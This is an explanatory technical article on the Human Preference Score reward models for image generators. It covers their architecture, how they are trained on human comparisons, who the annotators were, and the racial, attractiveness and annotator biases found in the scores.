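# The Human Preference Score: a learned reward for image generation and its biases

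## What a preference score is and why image generators need one

The Human Preference Score (HPS) is a family of models that take a text prompt and an image generated from it and return a number, which is meant to be higher the more people would like the image. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and their collaborators published version 1 in March 2023 and version 2 that June. Version 2.1 followed, and *HPSv3* (2025) introduced version 3. Each version learned from a collection of human choices between images, the Human Preference Dataset (HPD). Researchers use the score to compare image generators and to change what they produce, so a bias in the score can affect the images.

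### From noise to picture

Most text-to-image generators today are diffusion models or close relatives that use flow matching, as Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) note in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that diffusion could produce high-quality images. Their training procedure adds random noise to a real picture at one of 1,000 strengths and has a neural network estimate the added noise. The strongest noise leaves almost nothing but static. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure random noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the program removes a little of it, until a clean image remains.

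A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers). In Stable Diffusion, the open generator used in much of the research on HPS, cross-attention layers feed those vectors into the network at every denoising step. This design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). The network denoises a compressed code for the image, and a decoder turns the finished code into pixels. Two runs with the same prompt but different starting noise give different pictures, often of quite different quality.

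This training teaches the network to produce pictures that resemble its training set, without taking account of whether anyone likes them. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced HPS in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*. They pointed to the awkward limbs and facial expressions in generated people, and to users who had to make several images and pick out a usable one. One remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further, on a smaller set of examples or toward a new objective, so that its internal weights shift. But someone or something must first decide which outputs are better, for many thousands of images, and human judges are slow and expensive.

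### CLIP and cosine similarity

An automatic judge must be able to compare images with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that does this. HPS versions 1 and 2 are fine-tuned copies of CLIP.

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, that produce vectors of the same length. Radford's team trained them on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each training step pulled the two vectors of every true pair together and pushed apart the vectors of the roughly one billion mismatched combinations in the batch. After enough steps, the vector for a photograph of a dog is close to the vector for "a photo of a dog" and far from the one for "a bowl of soup".

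Two vectors are "close" here when the angle between them is small. The cosine of that angle is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length one, the cosine is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) give 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a close match, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) give 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same.

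The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a prompt and an image. It measures how well the image fits the prompt, so a portrait with three arms may still score well for "portrait of a woman".

### Why the older measures fell short

Before 2023, researchers mostly judged image generators with the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Both pass images through Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into categories. The Inception Score is high when the network assigns each image to one category with confidence and the whole set covers many categories. FID summarises the network's internal features for a set of generated images and a set of real ones as two bell-shaped distributions, then measures the distance between them, so a lower FID is better.

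Wu and colleagues tested the Inception Score and FID on choices people had already made. Their data came from a public channel on the chat service Discord, where users typed a prompt, received a few images and sent their favourite back for refinement. That gave 25,205 choices among 98,807 images. If the measures tracked preference, the chosen images should have scored better than the rejected ones. The Inception Score was 16.27 for the chosen images and 16.23 for the rejected, each with a standard deviation above 0.5. FID compares generated images with real ones, so the researchers took 10,000 prompts and found the closest match for each in LAION, a large public collection of captioned images. FID showed no significant difference either.

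The paper offers three explanations. Image classifiers like Inception rely more on texture than shape, so a misplaced arm with convincing skin has little effect on the score. Inception was also trained on photographs, while the users had asked for oil paintings and cyborgs. Finally, neither measure takes the prompt as an input, so neither can assess whether the image matches what the user asked for.

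But this was a hard test for both measures, because the images for each prompt came from one generator with the same settings except for the random seed. FID is usually used to compare whole generators, and a measure could fail this test but still rank generators sensibly.

Two groups checked this while building rival scores. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, a copy of CLIP fine-tuned on web app users' choices between images generated from their own prompts. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score of the same name, which started from a different image-and-text model, BLIP, and learned from about 137,000 comparisons by recruited and trained annotators.

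Xu's team ranked six generators by human judgement and by FID and found a rank correlation of 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Part of that mismatch may come from the prompts, since the human judges saw images made from real users' prompts, while the FID figures came from captions of everyday photographs. Kirstain's team used photograph captions for both. They tested three generators, each at three values of the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt influences the image. Across these nine set-ups, FID's correlation with human judgement was −0.900, meaning that people tended to like the images less when the FID was better. PickScore's correlation on the same images was 0.917. Kirstain and colleagues suspect that the guidance scale explains FID's negative correlation, because high values give vivid images that people tend to prefer but that look less like ordinary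 photographs. With only three generators in the sample, the figure may reflect that setting more than FID in general, but it is still a bad result for a measure that people used to decide which generator was best.

The plain CLIP score did somewhat better, since it takes the prompt into account. On 5,000 of the Discord choices, Wu and colleagues found that the two largest open CLIP models picked the user's favourite 32.9% and 33.1% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing. CLIP was a reasonable starting point because it already captured some information about preference.

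### Learning from comparisons

Ratings on an absolute scale are awkward to learn from, because one person's seven is another's five. It is easier to show someone two images for the same prompt and ask which they prefer. To get from many such pairwise comparisons to a score for each image, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) sets out for image generators. It assumes that the chance of one image beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

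P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two images have equal scores, each has a predicted probability of 50% of being chosen. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring image's probability to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Some real scores show the size of the gaps involved. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, published average scores for some twenty generators. On photographic prompts Stable Diffusion 2.0 averaged 27.46, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 averaged 27.24 and an older OpenAI model, GLIDE, averaged 24.50. These numbers are cosine similarities multiplied by 100. (Some papers skip the multiplication; Mannering and colleagues, for instance, print a score of 0.30 where others would print 30.)

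Suppose three images for one prompt have those scores, and suppose the formula uses the same factor of 100, the ceiling that Radford's team set when training CLIP. The Stable Diffusion image scores 0.22 higher than the DALL·E 2 image, and sigmoid(0.22) is about 0.55, so the model predicts that 55 people in 100 would choose the Stable Diffusion image. Its lead over the GLIDE image is 2.96, which raises the prediction to 95 in 100. An increase of less than 0.03 in the raw cosine gap accounts for that change.

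Agreement among human annotators also depended on which image generators they were comparing. Annotators for version 2 agreed with one another 93.1% of the time when comparing images from GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 2.0, but only 66.0% of the time when comparing images from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0.

Bradley–Terry gives each image one score for everybody, a simplification that matters for every question of bias. If 60 people in 100 prefer image A and 40 prefer image B, the best fit is a score gap of about 0.41. The fit is the same whether the 40 are scattered at random or form a community with consistent tastes of its own. A program that picks the image with the higher score will show A to all 100.

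### What the score is for

The least risky use of a preference score is ranking generators. Wu, Hao and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,200 prompts, 800 each for animation, concept art, painting and photography. They run a generator on every prompt and report its average score in each style. A flaw in the score can put a generator in the wrong place in the ranking, but it doesn't change the generator's images.

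A preference score can also select the best of many images. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the noise and the wording, and kept the image with the highest PickScore for each prompt. Human judges preferred it to an ordinary single image 71.4% of the time. Preference scores can also sort training data. In the first HPS paper, Wu and colleagues used their score to divide existing generated images into preferred and non-preferred groups, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on both, with a marker on the non-preferred images so that the generator could learn what to avoid.

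The score can also serve as a reward, the quantity that an optimisation procedure tries to maximise. A model used this way is called a reward model. Some procedures change the generator's weights, while others adjust only the starting noise. A flaw in the score does the most damage in this use, because the procedure searches for whatever raises the score, whether or not people would call it an improvement. Mannering and colleagues report that most of the open-weight image generators on LMArena, a site that ranks models by visitors' votes, have had some form of training on human preferences.

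### Three senses of bias

Critics of preference scores use the word "bias" for several faults, and it pays to keep three of them apart.

*Annotator bias* is a difference between the people whose choices went into the score and the people whose preferences the score is meant to represent. Version 1 was trained on choices by 2,659 users of a single Discord community. Wu and colleagues warned that the data represent the taste of a small portion of the world's people and may lean toward the taste of those active on that channel.

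*Score bias* is a systematic difference in score between images that differ only in something irrelevant to the request and image quality. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same prompts to score sets of images that were as alike as possible except for the perceived race or gender of the person shown. HPS version 2 generally gave images of White people the highest scores, even when the prompt was an unflattering word such as "dishonest".

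*Output shift* is a change in what a generator depicts, caused by optimising for the score. The same researchers took images generated from prompts that did not mention race, in which a classifier had labelled the people as non-White. They then adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPS, and on average 89.2% of the images ended up labelled White.

The claims that skewed annotators produce a skewed score and that a skewed score produces skewed pictures each need their own evidence. An unrepresentative group of annotators may share everyone else's taste on the feature in question, so their bias may not show up in the score. A representative group can also produce a biased score. In a study of 47 people, Mannering and colleagues found that participants tended to rank the faces they found more attractive as better images, even when comparing two real photographs. If most people do this, a score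 trained on the choices of a larger and more varied panel will have the same bias. Bias may also come from the starting model. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that CLIP, which has had no training on preferences, generally scores images of Black people lowest.

Even if a score favours a feature, optimising for that score may leave the feature unchanged, because other changes, perhaps to colour or contrast, may raise the score more easily. Mannering and colleagues state that their correlations between attractiveness and score do not establish a causal effect, so they ran separate optimisation experiments.

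A shift in the pictures also doesn't prove that the score caused all of it. Generators have strong defaults, and Abdel Magid's team had to search for starting noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". Disturbing that noise might bring the default back regardless of the reward. One way to check is to swap the reward. With plain CLIP in place of HPS, 36.2% of the non-White images turned White, so the size of the shift depends heavily on which score is used as the reward.

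## How the three versions compute the score

Versions 1, 2 and 2.1 of HPS are CLIP models with retrained later layers. Version 3 replaces CLIP with a model about seven times as large, which processes the prompt and the image together.

### Version 1: picking one image out of two to four

Wu and colleagues started from CLIP ViT-L/14. The name stands for a large vision transformer that works on squares 14 pixels wide. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 256 such squares, and the image encoder turns each into a vector. Over 24 layers these vectors mix information from across the picture, and the encoder ends with one vector of 768 numbers for the whole image. The text encoder has 12 layers and produces a vector of the same length for the prompt. Neither encoder has access to the other's input, so the prompt and the image meet only in the last step:

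HPS = 100 × cosine(text vector, image vector)

This is the CLIP score times 100. It is a preference score because training changed the encoders' weights.

Each training example consisted of a prompt, two to four images that a user had received for it, and the user's choice among them. The model scores each image, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. Training minimizes the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the chosen image's probability.

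Suppose four images score 22, 21, 20 and 20. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The loss is 0.49 if the user chose the first image and 1.49 if the user chose the second. The training step then adjusts the weights to raise the chosen image's score and lower the others, with larger adjustments when the chosen image had a low probability.

CLIP's original training used much the same formula, but most of the wrong captions described something else entirely, so recognising the subject of the picture was usually enough to find the right one. Here all the candidate images come from one prompt and usually show the same subject. To lower the loss, the model has to learn what else separates the chosen picture from the rest, such as a well-formed hand or a better composition. After enough examples, the text vector for "portrait of a woman" should lie closest to the kind of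 portrait that users picked, which may differ from the most typical portrait.

Wu and colleagues trained only the last 10 layers of CLIP's image encoder and the last 6 of its text encoder. They held back 5,000 of the 25,205 choices for testing and went through the rest once in batches of five, a very short training run of about 4,000 updates. They also padded the images instead of using CLIP's usual crop to the central square, which can cut off a head or a foot that influenced the user's choice.

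Because the image and text encoders are separate, a richly coloured photograph has the same vector whether the prompt is "sunset" or "tax office". If training moves all the text vectors slightly toward rich colour, every richly coloured image scores higher for every prompt. This bias lowers the loss if users tend to choose the more colourful of several images, and the model can acquire it without learning anything about how well an image fits its prompt.

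### Version 2: a larger CLIP and pairs of images

For version 2, Wu and colleagues kept the design and took a bigger starting model, ViT-H/14 from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. The H stands for "huge": the model has 32 image layers, 24 text layers and nearly a billion weights, more than twice as many as ViT-L/14. Each training example now contained exactly two images. The model first computes a scaled similarity for each:

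s = cosine(text vector, image vector) / τ

The Greek letter τ (tau) is the temperature, a single number that training adjusts along with the other weights. A low temperature turns a small difference in cosine into a confident prediction. Softmax over the two images then gives the predicted probability that a person prefers image 1:

p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a predicted set of probabilities is from a target set. With y₁ and y₂ as the targets, it is

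loss = y₁(log y₁ − log p₁) + y₂(log y₂ − log p₂)

The targets are simple. According to *HPS v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the README file of the authors' GitHub repository (tgxs002/HPSv2), the training data mark the preferred image with a 1. If a person preferred image 1, then y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0. This is called a one-hot label. The second term vanishes, because 0 × log 0 counts as 0, and since log 1 is also 0, only −log p₁ remains. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(s₁) gives

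p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)) = sigmoid(s₁ − s₂)

That is the Bradley–Terry formula, so minimising this KL loss is the same as making the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. The supplement to *HPSv3* works through the same derivation and extends it to PickScore and ImageReward, whose training losses differ in name but have the same goal. (In one step the supplement has the two scores in the wrong order inside the sigmoid, but its final formula is correct.)

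The KL divergence also works with targets that aren't one-hot. If 60 people in 100 preferred image 1, the researchers could set the targets to 0.6 and 0.4, and the loss would be smallest when the model also predicted 60% for image 1. With a one-hot label, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, however close the decision was. Only similar pairs with the opposite result limit the gap.

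When two images differ by one point of HPS, the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose the higher-scoring one. For example, scores of 28 and 27 correspond to cosines of 0.28 and 0.27. Dividing these by the temperature of 0.01 gives scaled similarities of 28 and 27, which differ by 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the recorded person chose the higher-scoring image and 1.31 if they chose the other.

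The temperature can't fall below 0.01, because the training code caps the multiplier 1/τ at 100, as Radford's team did for CLIP. At that minimum, a one-point gap gives a prediction of 73%, the most confident possible for a gap of that size. At a temperature of 0.02, the same gap would give 62%. Percentages calculated from published version 2 scores with the factor of 100, including those in the previous section, are therefore upper limits on the model's confidence. The temperature doesn't affect the ranking, because the published score is 100 times the cosine.

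Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons each. That is about 512,000 comparisons, less than one full pass through the 645,000 pairs in the training split. Wu and colleagues retrained the last 20 image layers and the last 11 text layers. They left the other 12 image layers, more than a third of the image encoder, and the other 13 text layers as OpenCLIP had trained them on web images. Version 2 had about 25 times as many training comparisons as version 1, so they could retrain more of the model.

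### Version 2.1: one line of documentation

Many later papers use version 2.1, but it has little documentation. The README's list of updates describes it as a model "trained on higher quality datasets". The entry is dated 09/02/2024, which probably means 9 February, the eve of Chinese New Year, because the entry includes the greeting "Happy new year!", although the other entries put the month first. The README doesn't give the new datasets' names or sizes, or the new model's training settings.

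The architecture appears not to have changed between versions 2 and 2.1. The account xswu on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, whose name fits the lead author Xiaoshi Wu, uploaded the weights for both versions together. Each file is about 1.97 gigabytes, and their sizes differ by only 5,504 bytes. At two bytes per weight, each holds about 986 million weights, which matches ViT-H/14. An image-restoration project called Pref-Restoration also treats version 2.1 as a ViT-H/14 model. Its file *hpsv2_scorer.py* loads the version 2.1 weights and uses the ViT-H/14 tokenizer to split the prompt into word pieces.

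Version 2.1 spreads scores more widely than version 2. The README gives benchmark averages from both versions for the same 22 generators, and the gap between the best and the worst is 4.3 points in version 2 and 16.8 in version 2.1. SDXL Refiner 0.9, a 2023 model, leads Stable Diffusion 2.0 by 0.63 points under version 2 and by 4.96 under version 2.1. If both versions have a temperature of 0.01, version 2 would predict that people split 65 to 35 on a typical pair of images from these two generators, and version 2.1 would predict 99 to 1. Predictions as lopsided as 99 to 1 are hard to reconcile with how often people disagree about images, although the wider spread does make small improvements easier to detect.

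The ranking of the generators also changed. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 came first under version 2 but fifth under version 2.1, behind both SDXL models. Version 2.1 therefore rewards different qualities in an image, but nobody outside the team can say why without a description of its data. Researchers who find a bias in version 2.1 have no published account of the choices that might have caused it.

### Version 3: a vision-language model and a score with a spread

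Version 3 came out in August 2025 and appears to be the latest. The package page for *HPSv3* still listed only that release in May 2026, and the package page for *HPS v2* listed nothing after version 2.1 in July 2026.

Version 3 is built on Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model with about seven billion weights that can answer questions about a picture. One part of the model converts the image into a series of vectors, and a language model processes these in one sequence with the words of the prompt. The image therefore doesn't have to be compressed into a single vector before it is compared with the prompt, as it was by the encoder in versions 1 and 2. If the prompt asks for a red cup to the left of a blue plate, version 3 can compare the relevant words with the relevant parts of the picture. A multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network, then turns the language model's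 final features into the score.

That small network outputs a mean, μ, and a spread, σ, for each image. Together they describe a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) of plausible scores. A clearly good image might have a high mean and a small spread, while one that divides the annotators might have a similar mean but a large spread.

To predict which of two images a person would prefer, imagine drawing a score for each image at random from its own bell curve and putting the difference through the sigmoid, as in Bradley–Terry. The prediction is the average result over all possible draws. As a formula, with r for a drawn score and N for the height of the bell curve at that score, it is a double integral:

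P(A preferred to B) = ∬ sigmoid(r_A − r_B) · N(r_A; μ_A, σ_A) · N(r_B; μ_B, σ_B) dr_A dr_B

A simplified case gives the idea. Suppose image A has a mean of 5 and image B a mean of 4. With no spread, the prediction is sigmoid(1), or 73%. Now let each score be either one point above its mean or one point below, with equal chances. There are four equally likely combinations:

| Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Chance that a person prefers A |
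|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 73% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 5 | −1 | 27% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 73% |

The average is 67%. Full bell curves with a spread of 1 give about 68%, and with a spread of 3 the prediction falls to about 59%. The means are the same in every case, but the prediction moves closer to 50% as the scores become more uncertain.

As before, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. In the example, a spread of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.39 if the annotators preferred A, but lowers it from 1.31 to 1.13 if they preferred B. Training can therefore reduce the loss by widening the spread for images in comparisons where annotators often prefer the image with the lower mean, and narrowing it for images whose comparisons are predictable.

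The researchers justify this design by saying that earlier models ignored inconsistency among annotators. But their supplement shows that the earlier losses amount to Bradley–Terry, which already gives predictions like 60% for close decisions. For any single pair, narrowing the gap between the means also has the same effect as widening the spread. A gap of 0.74 with no spread, for example, also predicts 68%. The extra number can help only across many comparisons, by letting an image keep a high mean even though its results are erratic.

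The example code in the version 3 README keeps the mean and discards the spread, so in ordinary use people still get one number per image. Even the full bell curve couldn't show who disagrees with whom, and neither could plain Bradley–Terry.

The researchers trained version 3 on a much larger scale than before. They adjusted all the model's weights, using 1.5 million pairs twice on 48 graphics processors, in batches of 384, for roughly 7,900 steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 0.000002. They resized the images to 448 × 448 pixels while preserving their proportions, which gave the model about four times as many pixels as ViT-L/14. At two bytes per weight, version 3 needs at least 14 gigabytes of memory to run, compared with 2 for version 2. Training a generator on its reward also means running it on every image the generator makes.

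### Where version 3's gain came from

Version 3 has a new base model, a new loss and new training data, and the researchers ran comparisons that help separate the effects of these changes. In the first set, they kept the data and training settings fixed and changed the base model or the loss. The table gives each model's preference accuracy, the percentage of held-out human choices it predicted, on test sets from four collections. HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the second and third versions of the Human Preference Dataset.

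| Base model | Loss | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | not stated | 62.4 | 63.9 | 82.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | with spread | 57.9 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | plain ranking | 66.1 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | with spread | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

The new loss accounts for very little of the gain. It improves on plain Bradley–Terry ranking by 0.1 of a percentage point on HPDv2, 0.6 on HPDv3 and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic, its best result. Without repeated training runs, it's hard to tell whether a difference of half a point would appear again.

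The base model matters far more, but a vision-language model isn't automatically better than CLIP. The two-billion-weight Qwen model beats CLIP by 2.8 points on HPDv3 but does worse on the other three test sets. Most of the gain on HPDv3 comes with the large Qwen model, which scores 10.6 points higher than the small one. Size is the obvious explanation. Another possibility is that the training settings suited the large model and not the small one, since the researchers used the same settings for every row and may have chosen them with the large model in mind. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the small Qwen model scores 4.5 points lower on ImageReward than a CLIP model about half its size.

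Prompt length may explain some of the 13.4-point gap between CLIP and the 7B model, but it can't be the main reason. Some HPDv3 prompts are detailed descriptions of photographs that run to more than a hundred words, and CLIP's text encoder cuts them off after 77 tokens, or word pieces. The small Qwen model can process the whole text and still reached only 66.3%.

The second set of comparisons kept version 3's model and changed its training data. Putting both sets together gives the most informative result, because it shows what happens with the old and new data on each kind of model:

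| Accuracy on the HPDv3 test set | Trained on HPDv2 | Trained on version 3's data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 65.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.6 | 76.9 |

The top left figure is for HPS version 2. Training that kind of model on the new data didn't help, and using a model seven times as large with the old data added only 1.3 points. The large improvement required both changes. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because version 2 had its own training settings and froze some of its layers, but it is still good evidence that version 3's accuracy doesn't come from its architecture alone. It also suggests that ViT-H/14 couldn't make use of the larger and more varied set of choices, at least under these settings.

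This is limited evidence about preference in general, because much of the new training data came from the same collection effort as the HPDv3 test set, with the same instructions and many of the same generators. On the HPDv2 test set, the 7B model trained only on HPDv2 reached 82.3% and the smaller version 2 reached 83.3%, so the larger model did no better when the test data resembled the training data.

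### Why the numbers can't be compared across versions

The same generator can score near 27 in one paper and just below zero in another. The averages below come from the benchmarks published with each version.

| Version | Lowest average | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.55 (GLIDE) | 27.17 | 27.86 (Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0) |
| 2.1 | 14.51 (GLIDE) | 26.38 | 31.34 (SDXL Refiner 0.9) |
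| 3 | −0.24 (Stable Diffusion 2.0) | −0.24 | 10.55 (Kolors) |

In versions 1 to 2.1, a score is 100 times a cosine, so it must lie between −100 and 100, and in practice it stays in a narrow band. Version 3's small network can output any number. Zero has no special meaning on that scale, so a score of −0.24 doesn't mean that people dislike the image. The version 3 benchmark also uses its own 12,000 prompts, so the rows wouldn't be comparable even if there were a formula to convert between the scales.

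Training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. If every image for "a cat in a hat" gained five points, the gaps between them would stay the same, and so would the predicted probabilities and the loss. This is why the *HPS v2* README warns that comparisons are meaningful only between images from the same prompt. A cat picture with a score of 28 isn't necessarily better than a dog picture with 26. The README also warns against comparing scores from versions 2 and 2.1.

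Benchmark averages can be compared across generators because every generator works from the same prompts, so any offset a prompt adds to the score cancels when one average is subtracted from another. An audit for bias also needs to use the same prompts for each group it compares. If a researcher scores images of women with the prompt "a female doctor" and images of men with "a male doctor", the difference in scores may come from the wording rather than the images.

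Gaps between scores can also be misleading. The researchers criticise version 2 for giving identical scores to three recent generators, Playground v2.5, Infinity and Flux-dev. On their own benchmark, version 3 gives these three 10.27, 10.26 and 10.43. Version 3's scale is longer, but the largest gap, 0.17, still corresponds to a predicted preference split of no more than 54 to 46. Judging whether a gap is large requires converting it into a predicted preference with the right version's formula, and for version 3 the exact answer also depends on the spreads.

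For versions 1 to 2.1, scores printed without the factor of 100 lie between 0 and 1 in practice. *hpsv2_scorer.py*, for instance, returns the bare cosine. Someone who put two such scores straight into the sigmoid would get a 50.2% preference from a gap of 0.01, but the correct figure at a temperature of 0.01 is 73%. The file is also named for version 2 but loads the weights of version 2.1, so "HPSv2" in a paper may refer to either model. The size of a gap is hard to interpret without knowing which weights the researchers used and whether they multiplied by 100.

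## Whose choices the score learned from

Version 1 of HPS learned from hobbyists on a chat server, version 2 from 57 paid contractors, and version 3 from a mix of screened annotators and people who use image generators. The researchers call the result human preference in each case, although no version used a random sample of the public.

| | HPDv1 | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 25,205 choices among two to four images | 798,090 pairwise comparisons | 1.17 million pairwise comparisons |
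| Who chose | 2,659 Discord users | 57 paid contractors | Mainly screened annotators and Midjourney users |
| Whose prompts | The chooser's own | Other people's, edited by ChatGPT | Other people's, a captioning model's or the chooser's own |
| Votes per comparison | 1 | 1 in training, 10 in testing | 9 to 19 for new annotations |
| Record of who chose | Anonymous user number | None | None in the published records |

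### Discord users choosing for themselves

Wu and colleagues collected HPDv1 from the "dreambot" channels of the Stable Foundation server, a Discord community for Stable Diffusion users. They exported the chat history from 2 December 2022 to 18 January 2023 and searched it for messages in which a user sent an image back to the bot for refinement. They treated that image as preferred and the others for the same prompt as rejected. Users had four images to choose from for 94% of the prompts.

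The people choosing had written the prompts, so they were the best judges of whether an image matched what they wanted. They also had reason to choose with some care, since the next images depended on their pick. But the image someone wants to refine isn't always the one they like most. A rough picture with a good composition may be a better starting point than a finished but dull one. Also, users who disliked all four images and typed a new prompt left no choice to collect.

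No single person dominates the data. The average user made nine or ten choices, and the most active made 267, about 1% of the total. But all of them had sought out a specialist server and enjoyed making pictures there, which is why Wu and colleagues warned about whose taste the data represent. They also pointed out that experienced users wrote many of the prompts and had probably tuned the wording to get the best results from Stable Diffusion. The dataset doesn't include users' age, gender or country, so there is no way to measure how unusual the group was.

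The researchers left out images that users had made from uploaded pictures, because those pictures might be private. They also used the bot's detector to remove sexual or violent images, although some remain, according to the dataset's documentation.

### 798,090 comparisons from 57 people

For version 2, Wu, Hao and colleagues hired 25 men and 32 women and paid them 20 yuan an hour. Thirty-seven of the 57 were between 25 and 35. HPDv2 has about 32 times as many comparisons as HPDv1, but they come from about one forty-seventh as many people. The extra comparisons help a model learn these contractors' taste more precisely, but they don't show how that taste differs from other people's.

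The dataset also contains fewer separate judgements than its number of comparisons suggests. In the training set, a contractor ranked four images for the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking gives six pairwise comparisons, so the 645,090 training comparisons come from about 107,500 rankings. If a contractor put the best image last by mistake, three of the six comparisons would be wrong. Only one person ranked each training group, so there is no way to tell a mistake from an unusual taste. In the test set, ten people ranked each group, so its 153,000 comparisons cover about 15,300 different pairs.

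Wu, Hao and colleagues kept no record of which contractor made which choice. If the 57 contractors had split the training work equally, each would have ranked about 1,900 groups, but a few fast workers may have done far more. Without that record, no one can check whether the men and women preferred different images, or whether the older contractors disagreed with the younger ones.

A table in the paper calls the annotators experts, although the text says they had no art training. This is arguably an advantage for a score that is supposed to represent ordinary people. But a reader who sees only the table will think the score reflects professional judgement.

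Unlike the Discord users, the contractors had to work out what somebody else had wanted. Their guidance mentions machine translation of the prompts, so at least some of them presumably read translations. If a translation lost the word "etching", for example, a glossy photograph might seem to fit the prompt as well as an etching did. The guidance also put beauty ahead of prompt fidelity in some cases.

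The prompts came from COCO Captions, which describes everyday photographs, and DiffusionDB, which draws on the same Discord server as HPDv1. The hobbyists were no longer choosing the images, but they still supplied many of the subjects, along with their habits of wording. Users often add the name of ArtStation, a portfolio website for artists, to a prompt to get the polished look of fantasy and game illustration. The word "artstation" appeared in 28.5% of the source prompts.

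Wu, Hao and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts to reduce this bias, then generated the images from the rewritten text. The new prompts were more like ordinary requests, but ChatGPT's edits determined which of the users' stylistic wishes were dropped before any contractor saw an image. The team also filtered out sexual content, so the score was trained on few examples of how people judge such images.

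### A panel selected for agreement

For HPDv3, the researchers wanted more votes on each comparison and better annotators. They first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images. Prospective annotators then had to judge 20 of these pairs, picked at random, and agree with the artists on at least 16. Between 9 and 19 annotators then voted on each new pair. The researchers told them to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics together, and not to judge only by how well an image matched the prompt.

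*HPSv3* presents the entry test as a check on ability, but the test also keeps out many people whose taste differs moderately from the artists'. Someone who clicks at random has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 right. Someone who agrees with the artists' verdict 70% of the time has only a 24% chance of passing, compared with 96% for someone who agrees 90% of the time. The artists reached what the paper calls an 80% convergence rate. If that means a typical artist agreed with the group's verdict on 80% of pairs, that artist would fail the test more than one time in three.

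The researchers report average annotator agreement of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2, and take this as evidence that HPDv3 is more reliable. Some of the increase may come from the test, because removing many of the annotators likely to dissent raises agreement. Annotators also agree far more often when one generator is much better than the other, as with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, so adding easy pairs alone raises the average.

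It isn't clear who these annotators were. The supplement reports that 56% were women and 89% were between 18 and 40, and it mentions students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. The researchers recommend this mix for capturing the taste of "fashion-conscious consumers", a narrower group than the name "Human Preference Score" suggests. But the limitations section of the same document contradicts this description, stating that the team neither collected nor used information about age, ethnicity, professional expertise or cultural background. Perhaps the crowdsourcing service that supplied the annotators had these figures and the researchers obtained them later.

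Two sample records in the supplement raise further doubts. Both describe annotators as having correctly or incorrectly identified an image as synthetic, which is a different task from choosing the image they like better. The wording may be left over from another project. Only one of nine annotators in the first record and three of 19 in the second had a measured capability score, although all of them should have taken the entry test. Response times averaged 9.6 seconds in the first record and 5.7 in the second, and the fastest annotators answered in about one second. The second pair included a real photograph, so its prompt was probably one of the long machine-written captions, which nobody could read in that time.

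### How the photographs got in

HPDv3 includes 57,759 real photographs, which the researchers added to teach the model what very good images look like. They started with about five million pictures from the internet. They used an aesthetic predictor, a model that rates an image's looks without using a prompt, to remove those scoring below 4, then kept the top 10% in each of 12 categories. A vision-language model captioned the photographs, and image generators made competing pictures from those captions rather than from users' prompts.

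The categories follow the proportions in JourneyDB, a collection of prompts and images from the commercial generator Midjourney, so people who use image generators for fun again influenced the range of subjects. The researchers acknowledge that specialised areas such as medicine and physics may be missing.

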